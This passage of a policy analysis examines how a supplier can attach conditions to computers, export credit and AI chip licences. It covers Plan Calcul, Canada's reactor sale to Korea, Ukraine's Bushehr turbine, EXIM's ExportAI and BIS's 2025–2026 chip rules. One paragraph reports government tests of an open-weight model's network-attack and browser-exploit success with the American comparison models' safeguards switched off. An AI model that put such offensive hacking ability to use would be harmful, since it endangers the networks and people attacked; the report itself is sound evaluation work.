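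The plan's contents also suggest that the bomb was not its main purpose. According to Mounier-Kuhn, the government aimed at mid-range business machines, and its ideas for a very large computer remained vague. A government mainly worried about replacing the Control Data 6600 would be unlikely to have started with mid-range machines. France also obtained a partial settlement in October 1966, when the two finance ministers, Henry Fowler and Michel Debré, agreed that the civil side of the CEA could buy large American computers but its weapons division could not. The French government still carried on with the plan. The refusal probably made the plan more urgent and easier to defend politically, but France would probably have done something like it anyway.

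The plan was a disappointment as a substitute for American machines. The government had hoped to launch a self-supporting industry, but *Plan Calcul* finds that the state ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer. The civil CEA received a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and a large IBM machine the next year. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other European country, and Control Data alone had 32 computers there. The national company created under the plan merged with the American-linked Honeywell-Bull in 1976. The plan's research institute, now called Inria, lasted much longer.

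### Whether the refusal slowed the French bomb

France tested its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic test. China had gone from one to the other in less than three years. The American embargo on the best computers is a plausible explanation for France's slower progress, since designing a hydrogen bomb required enormous calculations.

Pierre Billaud, who directed the weapons design centre at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, gave other reasons for the delay. He said the defence ministry refused to fund hydrogen bomb research for years because it wanted simpler warheads for its aircraft and submarines. De Gaulle showed little impatience until 1965, when he realised that China might build a hydrogen bomb first, and then demanded a test by 1968. The scientists' main difficulty was that they did not know how to compress the fuel enough before heating it.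 They found the answer in 1967, helped by a tip from a foreign source.

The weapons division also had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch, though its scientists competed for time on them. In June 1965 the head of the fusion branch wanted all the computing power for a new program, which he thought was the only sure way to solve the problem. Billaud disagreed and removed him. More capacity might therefore have spared the centre a damaging quarrel and let it try more ideas. Billaud was defending his own side of that argument, which is a reason for caution, but the dates support him, since France met de Gaulle's deadline while the embargo on the weapons division was still in force.

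The refusal therefore did little or nothing to restrain France, which kept its weapons programme, found ways round the shortage and remained a customer for American computers. France couldn't replace the best machines, but it didn't need to do so to continue the programme.

Ten years later, France's weapons designers still wanted American computers. Nixon had secretly begun to help the French nuclear programme, at first without seeking a direct return, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. But the computer embargo remained in place, and in 1975 Control Data applied to sell the weapons division a CDC 7600. Some American officials wanted to make France sign the treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests in return, or take a more helpful position in the London suppliers' talks. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of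 the National Security Council Staff*, thought signing the treaty was far too much to ask for a single computer. They considered the suppliers' talks a more realistic target, but doubted that one machine gave enough leverage there either.

The following spring, Kissinger recommended approving the sale in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He wrote that refusal might slow French weapons work somewhat but would not stop it, and that France might make do by combining less advanced American computers it already had. He preferred to tell Giscard of the approval after good talks during Giscard's state visit, hoping France would help tighten the guidelines on reprocessing plants. Kissinger was now using an export licence to win over a rival supplier. France was a sensible target because its sales decisions affected American leverage over every country that wanted a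 reprocessing plant.

### Chinese chips as a second supplier

For AI chips, the alternative supplier to watch is China. Switching from Nvidia to another American company does not help a partner much, because the US government licenses both companies' exports.

Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker, was expected to produce about 805,000 of them in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). That was well short of Chinese demand, and Huawei was not exporting any. Even if it had sold a tenth of its output abroad, and each chip had matched an H100, its foreign customers together would have had about 80,500 chips, half of what the largest training run with a published estimate would need for 90 days.

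Huawei's chips also lag behind Nvidia's. By its own roadmap, Huawei will have no chip that can compete with Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027, and the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip. Huawei's software is also less mature, which makes training slower and more expensive. Of 103 Chinese models released in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba also rent American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, so for now China competes with other countries for compute more than it supplies them.

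The White House adviser David Sacks warned in 2025 that China was exporting Huawei chips together with DeepSeek's models to poorer countries. AI Frontiers replied that a chipmaker unable to meet demand at home was unlikely to sell much abroad. This argument is persuasive for the large orders a frontier programme needs, but it does not rule out a few subsidised clusters in countries Beijing wants to influence.

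West Germany could sell to Brazil because its reactor industry had spare capacity and needed orders. Huawei has no spare capacity and does not need the orders. This could change if Chinese companies started buying their chips elsewhere, which Washington made easier in December 2025 by allowing sales of the H200 to approved Chinese buyers. Every H200 that replaces a Huawei chip in China could free one for export. Another early indicator of whether Huawei could export is its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and American controls restrict. Analysts cited by AI Frontiers expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 unless it could import more of this memory.

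A supplier watching for a Chinese alternative should therefore pay more attention to deliveries than to announcements. The most telling sign would be a foreign customer training a large model on Chinese chips when it could have bought American ones. If that happened, the United States would have no equivalent of the London guidelines. It has agreements with some allies about chipmaking equipment, but none with China about the terms on which either country sells AI chips.

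### Domestic computing and models

Many governments are now paying for AI capacity of their own. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The UAE is building a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. India approved about $1.25 billion for its national AI mission in 2024 and later chose local companies to build Indian models. In 2025, South Korea picked five domestic teams to develop national models, and that October Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and companies.

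The Korean order alone equals about a third of Huawei's estimated output that year, before adjusting for quality. It also shows how little these programmes reduce dependence on American hardware. They give a country its own data centres and sometimes its own models, but most of the chips come from the United States. In the bargaining condition, they do little to change r but increase B, the value of continued American supply, because a partner with new data centres has more to lose from a chip cutoff.

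South Korea has the best prospects of going further. It makes advanced chips and much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and its start-ups design chips for running AI models. But a Korean chip made with American tools or software could still fall under American rules. An analyst should ask whether a domestic chip can be designed, manufactured and supplied with memory without any input that Washington controls.

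Even countries that can buy all the chips they want have trouble matching the leaders' scale. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries, the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They also estimate that the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Suppose a partner spends a tenth as much as the leaders and doubles its budget every year while they triple theirs. After three years, its budget will be eight times larger but only about one thirty-fourth of theirs.

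Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries can realistically control where models run, what data they use and who governs them, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Settling for that control would be much like the Plan Calcul's decision to aim at business machines while the largest computers came from America. It may well be good policy, because most government and business uses do not need the best model, but it would not protect a national frontier programme from an American demand.

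### Open-weight models

A partner can also get a strong model without training one. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download, so a country can run a Chinese model without asking the US government for a licence or the Chinese government for continued access.

The gap between these models and the best closed ones is now fairly small for many purposes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The British and American governments' AI institutes tested its hacking abilities, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a harder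 test of exploiting flaws in browser software, it gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference, and hacking is only one ability. Still, a country that wanted this ability for its own cyber defence could get a good part of it free.

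A partner would need far fewer chips to run Kimi K3 than to train it. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 35 of them could hold the model, with some more for working memory. A ministry serving many users at once would need many more, but nowhere near the tens of thousands required to train a frontier model. Most partners already have enough chips for this, and stopping future sales would not take them away.

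Open weights raise r for anything the partner wanted from American models, which weakens a threat to cut off access to those models. But they may also lower V, because a partner that can download most of what its own frontier programme would have produced loses less by giving the programme up. A lower V would help a supplier that fears a race more than it would help one that fears the capability itself, because the partner could still download that capability.

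A partner that relies on open-weight models also depends on developers continuing to release them. Woodward and Rogoyski find that open weights are a more capable hedge than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one. Nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded, but Moonshot could keep its next model closed, and a government that relied on Chinese models might come under American pressure to stop using them.

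### Whether conditions push partners away

Opponents of using chips as leverage argue that allies learn from every restriction to do without American technology, and they have recent evidence. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as proof that a supplier can withdraw access within days regardless of alliances. Chatham House draws a similar lesson from changes in chip policy and advises middle powers to spread their digital infrastructure across like-minded countries.

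AI Frontiers' figures on Huawei support the opposite view, that partners have no alternative. The article argues against exporting chips freely to China and elsewhere, which is a reason to stress how weak the competition is, but Chinese chips are scarce whether or not that argument is right.

Both sides can be right, because partners can want independence from American suppliers without being able to achieve it. France wanted independence from American computers in 1966 and had money, engineers and a determined president. In 1975 its weapons scientists were still trying to buy an American computer from Control Data. A partner that decided today to replace American AI chips would face a longer supply chain and a faster-moving leader than France did. On the evidence to late 2025, Huawei was at least two years from producing a rival to the H200, and an ally was further from having a complete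 non-American supply chain.

The French case is less encouraging about what a supplier can do with that time. The United States kept its lead in computers but did not stop France from building a hydrogen bomb, because the French could design one with the machines they had. An ally's frontier AI programme is more vulnerable to a cutoff, since it needs a steady supply of new chips to keep up. But if the ally settled for models somewhat behind the frontier, its existing chips and published weights might be enough, and the United States could then threaten to withhold only the improvement from those models to the best ones.

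Repeated demands would stiffen an ally's resistance, make it easier to justify spending tens of billions on an inferior substitute, and give private companies a reason to buy it. The Plan Calcul never won wide private demand. Its main customer was the French state, while much of the rest of the country kept buying American computers.

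## Attaching conditions to export finance

A country that can find other suppliers can often find other lenders too, so a lender has to choose carefully when to set conditions. As a project moves from planning to construction to operation, both sides have more to lose by stopping.

### When a lender can impose a condition

When an exporter bids for a large contract, the export credit agency may first issue a preliminary commitment stating the terms on which it expects to lend. Final approval commits the money, although EXIM must notify Congress before approving its largest loans. The agency then pays out the loan in stages once the borrower has met certain conditions.

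| Stage | What the lender can do | What the partner has at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary commitment | Announce that it will lend only if the partner gives up a programme | The cost of studies, since it can still choose another supplier |
| Final approval | Refuse or postpone the loan | Its chosen supplier and the project's timetable |
| Before the first payment | Hold back all the money until the partner has acted | Signed contracts, fees and its own down payment |
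| Staged disbursement | Hold back the next payment | An unfinished project |
| Default | Demand early repayment | The remaining debt on a finished project |

Before making the first payment, the lender risks little more than losing the sale. A condition that must be met by then suits a single act that the lender can verify, such as cancelling a contract or ratifying a treaty. It works less well for a lasting promise, such as not training large models for ten years, because the partner can only keep that promise after the money arrives.

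Staged payments let the lender respond to a breach during construction by withholding the rest of the loan. Suppose an agency lends $5 billion for a data centre in five payments of $1 billion. After the third payment, the partner has an unfinished building that earns nothing, and losing the last $2 billion would hurt it badly. But the agency would have $3 billion tied up in the same building, and the exporter would lose its remaining orders. A rich partner could also pay that $2 billion itself.

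The loan contract can also treat a broken promise as a default, which lets the lender demand the whole balance at once. This threat shrinks as the partner repays. If the partner repays the $5 billion in ten equal yearly instalments, it owes $2.5 billion after five years. A government with enough money could pay that off early, which would also end the condition. A guarantee gives the agency even less control, because a commercial bank has relied on it to lend the money, and withdrawing it would mostly hurt the bank.

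A lender that wants a promise to outlast the loan can have it written into an agreement between governments and lend only once that agreement is in force. The UAE had already renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States when EXIM's board approved finance for the Korean-built Barakah reactors, which used Westinghouse equipment. Repaying EXIM would not release the UAE from that commitment.

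### Canada's reactor sale to South Korea

Canada got South Korea to ratify the NPT in 1975, before committing to sell it a CANDU reactor. The CANDU ran on natural uranium, which Korea could buy from many countries, whereas its American reactors needed enriched fuel from the United States. Inspectors also found it harder to track the plutonium in a CANDU's used fuel. Jang (2017), in *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime*, reconstructed the negotiations from Korean, Canadian and American archives.

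Canada and South Korea had almost finished a nuclear cooperation agreement when India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. On 10 June the Canadian ambassador, John Stiles, brought stricter terms to Seoul. He mentioned informally that if Korea refused them, Canada would find it difficult to lend the money for the reactors, an estimated C$570 million. Korea's atomic energy research institute objected to the new limits on reprocessing, but the foreign ministry wanted to secure the loan and the reactor, and by early July the institute had given way. This is the clearest sign that export finance mattered. However, Canada was asking for a consent right over material from its own reactors, not a restraint on Korea's whole programme.

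Canada later demanded that South Korea ratify the NPT. The Canadian cabinet had worried about losing the order to the United States if it pressed too hard. But in November the Korean foreign minister, Kim Dong Jo, told his Canadian counterpart that he "might" ask his government to ratify if Canada made that a condition of the sale. This gave the cabinet reason to think Seoul would agree, and it imposed the condition in December.

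On 20 January 1975 Stiles warned that Canada would reconsider the sale if South Korea refused to ratify. Losing the sale would also have meant losing the loan, but the loan does not seem to have been the main attraction. When Korean ministers and officials met three days later, the trade and industry ministry doubted that borrowing from Canada made economic sense, but those present still recommended ratification. Park approved it on 7 March, and the National Assembly ratified the treaty on 19 March.

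Earlier historians often credited South Korea's ratification to American pressure, including an attempt in Congress to delay the Kori-2 loan. Jang shows that the attempt came too late. The Korean prime minister had already approved ratification when a senator introduced the resolution on 7 March, and the State Department wrote the same day that EXIM's approval did not depend on it. Jang concludes that the Canadian reactor was decisive. But the January meeting advised ratifying whether or not the reactor project went ahead, and the foreign ministry thought ratification desirable for other reasons. Canada may therefore have sped up a step that part of the government already favoured.

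Ratification did little to constrain Park at first. He continued his weapons programme until December 1976 and kept trying to buy the French reprocessing plant for most of 1975. But Canada withheld the nuclear agreement on which the reactor sale depended until January 1976, when Seoul cancelled the French contract. Canada thus used the same reactor to help obtain a second, much harder concession. Canadian export credit did eventually support the reactor, Wolsong-1, which a report on the website of the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC lists among the nuclear exports backed by EDC, Canada's export credit agency.

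### Ukraine and the Bushehr turbine

In 1998 Ukraine agreed not to supply a turbine for Iran's Bushehr nuclear power station. This was a diversion condition, because Ukraine lost a customer but kept its turbine industry. The case is still useful evidence about finance because Washington offered export credit as part of the payment.

Russia was building the $850 million plant, and Turboatom, a Ukrainian state company in Kharkiv, was to supply a $45 million turbine, according to the Arms Control Association. President Leonid Kuchma promised in April 1997 to stay out of the project, then reconsidered when the factories objected. *US-Ukrainian Nuclear Cooperation* (Zaborsky 1999) describes the American offer of EXIM credits, small-business loans, joint ventures, cooperation in space and a nuclear agreement. If Ukraine supplied the turbine, it would get neither American aid nor the agreement.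 Russia offered its own credits to help finish two Ukrainian reactors, at Rivne and Khmelnytskyi, and threatened to stop ordering Ukrainian components. Kuchma sided with Washington in March 1998, during a visit by Secretary of State Madeleine Albright.

| American offer | What followed |
|---|---|
| Nuclear cooperation agreement | Signed in May 1998 |
| Help for the nuclear fuel industry | About $30 million promised under the agreement, then a fuel programme with Westinghouse in 2000 |
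| EXIM credits and small-business loans | None appears in Zaborsky's account of the results a year later |
| Investment in the Kharkiv region | An official initiative, which had stalled by 1999 |

The two governments could sign an agreement themselves, but the credits and investments also depended on companies and lenders who expected to get their money back. In 1998 Ukraine's nuclear plants collected in cash only 5.5% of the value of the electricity they produced, so they would have struggled to give EXIM the reasonable assurance of repayment it requires. Albright said that "investors recognize no strategic partner". A promise of export credit may therefore be worth little to a partner that has no sound project or cannot repay.

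Under the promised fuel help, the United States and Ukraine launched a programme in June 2000 for Westinghouse to provide fuel, training and technology, according to NTI's *Ukraine Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. But this did not compensate the people who had lost the Iranian business. Jamestown Foundation's *Kyiv's Pullout from Bushehr Boomerangs in Kharkiv* reports that Turboatom's managers said they had also lost Russian orders worth far more than the turbine. The foundation put the expected revenue lost by Kharkiv's factories at nearly $100 million. Washington set up the Kharkiv Initiative to attract American investment to the region, but in February 1999 an official newsletter for investors listed only one US-Ukrainian joint venture there, dating from 1994.

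A Russian company designed and built a replacement turbine for Iran in about three and a half years, according to a statement carried by RuStocks. An American official had claimed that Iran could not buy a substitute off the shelf. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Ukraine later rejected the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's terms for a $215 million loan to complete the Rivne and Khmelnytskyi reactors, including an increase in electricity prices, and made a financing agreement with Moscow instead. A borrower that will change lenders to avoid raising electricity prices will probably also do so to keep a programme it values more.

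### What cheap credit is worth

For a partner that can borrow elsewhere, the financial value of export credit is the interest it saves. Suppose it borrows $5 billion for a data centre at two percentage points below the market rate and repays the loan in ten equal yearly instalments. It owes $5 billion during the first year, $4.5 billion during the second and so on, down to $0.5 billion during the tenth. These balances add up to $27.5 billion, so the total saving is:

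0.02 × $27.5 billion = $550 million

At a discount rate of 7%, the saving is worth about $425 million when the partner takes out the loan. Since EXIM lends at most 85% of the contract price, the contract would be worth at least $5.9 billion, and the saving would be about 7% of that. The same loan would matter less on a larger project. Chavez (2025) estimates in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that Stargate UAE, the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, could cost about $14.4 billion, so the saving would be about 3% of the cost.

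The partner also receives most of the saving early. After five years, only $150 million of the $550 million is still to come. If the partner then wanted to escape a restraint condition, it could refinance at the market rate and lose at most that $150 million, plus any fees.

A rich ally would probably save less than two percentage points in interest by borrowing from EXIM. *U.S. Approach to Financing Role* (Farrell 2016) explains that EXIM bases the rate on its direct loans on the ten-year US Treasury rate plus a spread. The OECD arrangement is meant to make exporters compete on price and quality instead of finance. A government that could borrow at half a point above EXIM's rate would save only about $138 million before discounting. It could also seek financing from another export credit agency. EDC, for example, has provided about C$360 million in financing for SK ecoplant, a South Korean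 company that builds AI infrastructure.

Gulf governments hardly need export credit. According to Yu, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, recently joined other investors in buying a data-centre company valued at roughly $40 billion. A government with that much money is unlikely to give up a frontier AI programme to save a few hundred million dollars in interest.

Export credit is worth far more to a country that could not otherwise build the project, because the credit then brings it the project's whole net benefit. When EXIM examined lending for two more South Korean reactors in 1979, it expected them to save the country about $6.6 billion in foreign exchange between 1986 and 1997 compared with oil-fired plants, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Loan Application for Korea Nuclear Units 7&8* (2012). A poor country might value a data-centre loan in the same way, but it is unlikely to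 have a frontier AI programme to give up. It may also have other lenders. Two Singaporean banks, according to Yu, arranged a $378 million loan for data centres in Indonesia. The loan was in rupiah, which reduced the risk that a fall in the currency would make the debt unaffordable.

### The American AI Exports Program

The United States now uses public finance to spread American AI, the opposite of what a restraint condition would do. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. It promotes "full-stack" packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, which must comply with export controls, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). The department invited groups of companies to propose packages between April and June 2026. Those it selects get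 help from American diplomats and priority for both BIS licence applications and federal finance, according to its *AI Consortia*.

The money can come from EXIM or the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which mainly supports private projects in developing countries. The US Trade and Development Agency helps prepare projects. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Promoting the Stack*, the administration wants these bodies and the State Department to arrange deals that meet American security requirements. A poorer country could therefore receive American help from the first studies to construction, but a rich ally would probably deal mainly with EXIM.

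EXIM (2026) launched its part of the effort, ExportAI, in May 2026 and said it could unlock "potentially billions" in financing. It renamed the initiative ExportSI after the government adopted the term "super intelligence" that September. EXIM offers insurance and guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for longer ones. It has relaxed its rules on American content so that it can finance some foreign parts of a qualifying package. Exporters now submit a simple statement instead of detailed certificates. Buyers must still give a reasonable assurance of repayment.

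EXIM has more than $100 billion in unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. Its known lending for data centres is tiny by comparison, and its launch announcement for ExportAI did not name any loans. For advanced chips, the exporter would also need a Commerce licence before EXIM could finance the deal, according to Particle.news' *EXIM Board Set to Vote on ExportAI Program* (2026). The licensing decision therefore comes first, and it is the harder test for a partner to pass.

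EXIM's published terms for ExportSI do not require the buyer to limit its own AI or chip programme. They cover what the exporter sells, how much of it is American and whether the buyer can repay. The program's wider requirements, on security and export controls, cover how the buyer handles American technology. A country that buys a complete American package might well lose interest in building its own models, but it would not have promised to stop.

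Washington could still conveniently add a restraint condition to the program, because Commerce would be offering faster licensing and access to finance together. Washington could require a signed agreement on the partner's largest training runs before EXIM made its first payment. The president would first have to make the national-interest determination that EXIM's charter requires. American exporters would probably object, since the program exists to help them win customers, and a customer that rejected the condition might buy elsewhere.

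### Whether finance decides who controls the capacity

Yu argues that financing and operating contracts, more than chip licences, determine who controls a data centre. These contracts can specify who may use the chips, who sets the prices and what happens if the partners fall out. Paying for the building does not guarantee control. Yu cites a study of 46 announced African AI projects, totalling $12.7 billion, which found that a few global technology companies kept control of the computing. A lender could use such contracts to demand records of what runs on the chips, and Yu points out that a government cannot enforce the promises it has received if it cannot check what is running.

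The Gulf deals that Chavez compares support the distinction between ownership and control. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in the Emirati company G42 and a seat on its board. Microsoft also runs its own cloud service inside G42's data centres, under an agreement that provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. At Stargate UAE, G42 supplies the money and owns the buildings, while American companies are expected to run the main AI systems. In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, the state-owned company HUMAIN plans to both own and operate its Nvidia-powered data centres.

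Emirati money did not secure Emirati control of Stargate UAE, probably in large part because of American export licences. Chavez reports that under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 400,000 going to American companies operating there. When the US government approved chip exports to a Microsoft-run facility in the country in 2024, it also restricted access to the chips. American negotiators could therefore use licences, without lending any money, to influence who would operate the chips.

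Yu's argument is more convincing for countries that depend on foreign money, because the lender or investor can insist on an American operator. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends American-run cloud services for exports to countries that are not close allies. The American operator could refuse to let a local developer train a very large model. This arrangement would resemble the foreign-run facility that a supplier might request as a restraint, but the country would still be free to build its own data centre.

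A lender may get another chance to impose terms when the chips need replacing. Yu notes that processors become outdated long before the buildings that house them. On the $5 billion loan, a partner that wanted new chips after five years would still owe $2.5 billion for the old project, and might need to borrow again. A rich partner could pay for the replacements itself, but would still need an American export licence to buy the most advanced ones.

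## Attaching conditions to AI chip licences

Export licences apply even to partners too rich to need export credit. Since 2024 the US government has used its licensing rules to impose substantial requirements on foreign data centres and their governments, mostly to keep computing power away from China.

### How a licence comes to carry conditions

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 10,000 H100s from a server maker. Since November 2026 the destination alone has been enough to require a licence.

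BIS then reviews the application under its published policy for that kind of sale. It normally approves under a presumption of approval, refuses under a presumption of denial, and otherwise decides case by case. It decides applications for Malaysia case by case and considers the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS, according to the law firm Katten's guide, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives Malaysia's government a reason to tighten its controls if it wants more data centres, even though it has signed no agreement.

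If BIS approves the sale, it can add conditions, such as a limit on who may rent the chips. These conditions bind the Malaysian company but not Malaysia's government.

BIS can also write conditions into the review policy, so that applicants know how to get better treatment. In January 2026 it stopped presuming it would deny licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and agreed to consider sales case by case if the applicant met certain conditions, including checks on customers and remote access (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

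Another method is to approve data centres in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let exporters supply approved data centres under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that a company's application also required the host country to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure".

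### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, days before it left office. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain AI models. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but exempted some buyers and capped how many chips others could buy.

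| Group | Members | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No limit on quantity |
| Capped countries | Everyone else, including Poland, Portugal, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | A default national allocation of 790 million TPP |
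| Restricted countries | Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

The cap applied to several countries that the United States had promised to defend, including Poland and Portugal, which belong to NATO but were not on the exempt list.

A capped country could get up to twice its allocation by giving Washington satisfactory national security commitments, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). BIS also judged individual applications by the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security terms the recipient had accepted, as Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains. A government that wanted more chips therefore had to offer better protection for them, but did not have to limit what its developers trained.

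A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large companies could apply for approval to build data centres in many countries. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), companies with the widest approval had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country elsewhere. An American cloud company could build in Poland on those terms, but its data centres there could hold only a small share of its chips.

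The national cap would not at first have stopped a country from training a large model. The default allocation equals about 50,000 H100s. A country that put them all in one cluster and ran them at 40% of peak speed could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the largest with a published estimate by September 2025, would take about 10 months, or 5 with a doubled allocation.

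If the cap had stayed fixed while the frontier advanced, it would have become far more restrictive. The same 50,000 chips would take about 320 years to complete the training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP that Belfield thought possible by 2030. A capped ally with no other source of chips would have fallen behind without ever promising to do so.

### From national caps to individual deals

The caps never took effect in practice. In May 2025, when most of the rule's requirements were due to begin, BIS announced that it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American partners and allies had protested. The announcement left exporters unsure which parts of the rule still reflected BIS's views. In June 2026 BIS had to clarify that exporters still needed licences for chips meant for companies headquartered in an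 arms-embargoed country or Macau, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

Without national caps, Washington negotiated with the Gulf states individually. It reached the preliminary agreement with the UAE described earlier. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN to each buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, on the condition that they meet security and reporting requirements.

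These quantities are generous for countries that Washington might have wanted to keep from developing frontier AI. A Blackwell chip is more powerful than an H100, so either company could use 35,000 of them to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in less than 90 days. Under the preliminary agreement, Emirati companies would receive up to 100,000 chips a year, which would allow much larger runs. American companies would control most of the new capacity, but the UAE would have enough to develop its own large models.

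On 10 July 2026 BIS also improved the UAE's legal status under its system of country groups, which reflect how far it trusts each country and what concerns it has. It removed the UAE from Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and added it to Group A:5, which contains close partners. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS cited the UAE's status as a major defence partner, its support for American security interests and its commitments to protect sensitive technology.

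Chip exports to the UAE remained limited after the upgrade. BIS created a list of approved companies for advanced computing goods, so a business did not qualify just by being Emirati. The UAE got easier access to American chips in return for keeping them secure and making the investment in American AI infrastructure that Washington sought. Neither term required the UAE to give up an AI programme.

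### The November 2026 rule on data centres

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import American chips could often rent them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, largely closes the rental route for big customers.

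An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s, to companies from a restricted country. A company counts as Chinese, for example, if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary renting the chips is located. BIS decides these licence applications case by case.

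Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the threshold if the sites operate as a single pool. Holland & Knight point out that the rule also covers a customer from outside the restricted countries that trains or helps to train models for a company from a restricted country, or supplies models to one.

It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers. Suppose a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Together they use about 12.7 million TPP, above the threshold, but each uses only about 6.3 million. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that covered companies receive at a site, which suggests adding the two together. Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group. A cautious operator would apply the threshold to the combined total until BIS clarifies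 the point.

An older control can apply even below the threshold. BIS says a licence was already required if a company from a restricted country bought the chips or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. A Chinese company renting 300 of a small centre's 500 H100s would meet that test, although it would be using only about 4.7 million TPP. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about past deals are contestable because operators had relied on the agency's earlier view of remote computing.

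The exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are. If the operator will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt. Under the consent right over installed chips, a change of use counts as a new transfer, so a data centre in Japan would need permission to start serving a large Chinese customer with chips it installed years ago.

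Centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep supplying them. Otherwise they face future export restrictions. The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those in online shops, but not systems that generate anything new.

BIS may have trouble defending the whole rule in court. WilmerHale point out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote computing, and that Congress has not passed it. If BIS needed that bill, it may lack the authority for parts of the rule. A partner that expects a court to strike those parts down has less reason to change its behaviour.

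### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS cited the higher risk of diversion. These countries include Thailand, a treaty ally, and important hosts of new data centres.

This part of the rule has a large exemption. An exporter needs no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the shipments every month. A Malaysian company must therefore wait for BIS to decide its case, while an American competitor can build in Malaysia without applying. The exemption does not cover the separate control on serving Chinese companies, so the American operator would still need a licence to rent them more than 12 million TPP.

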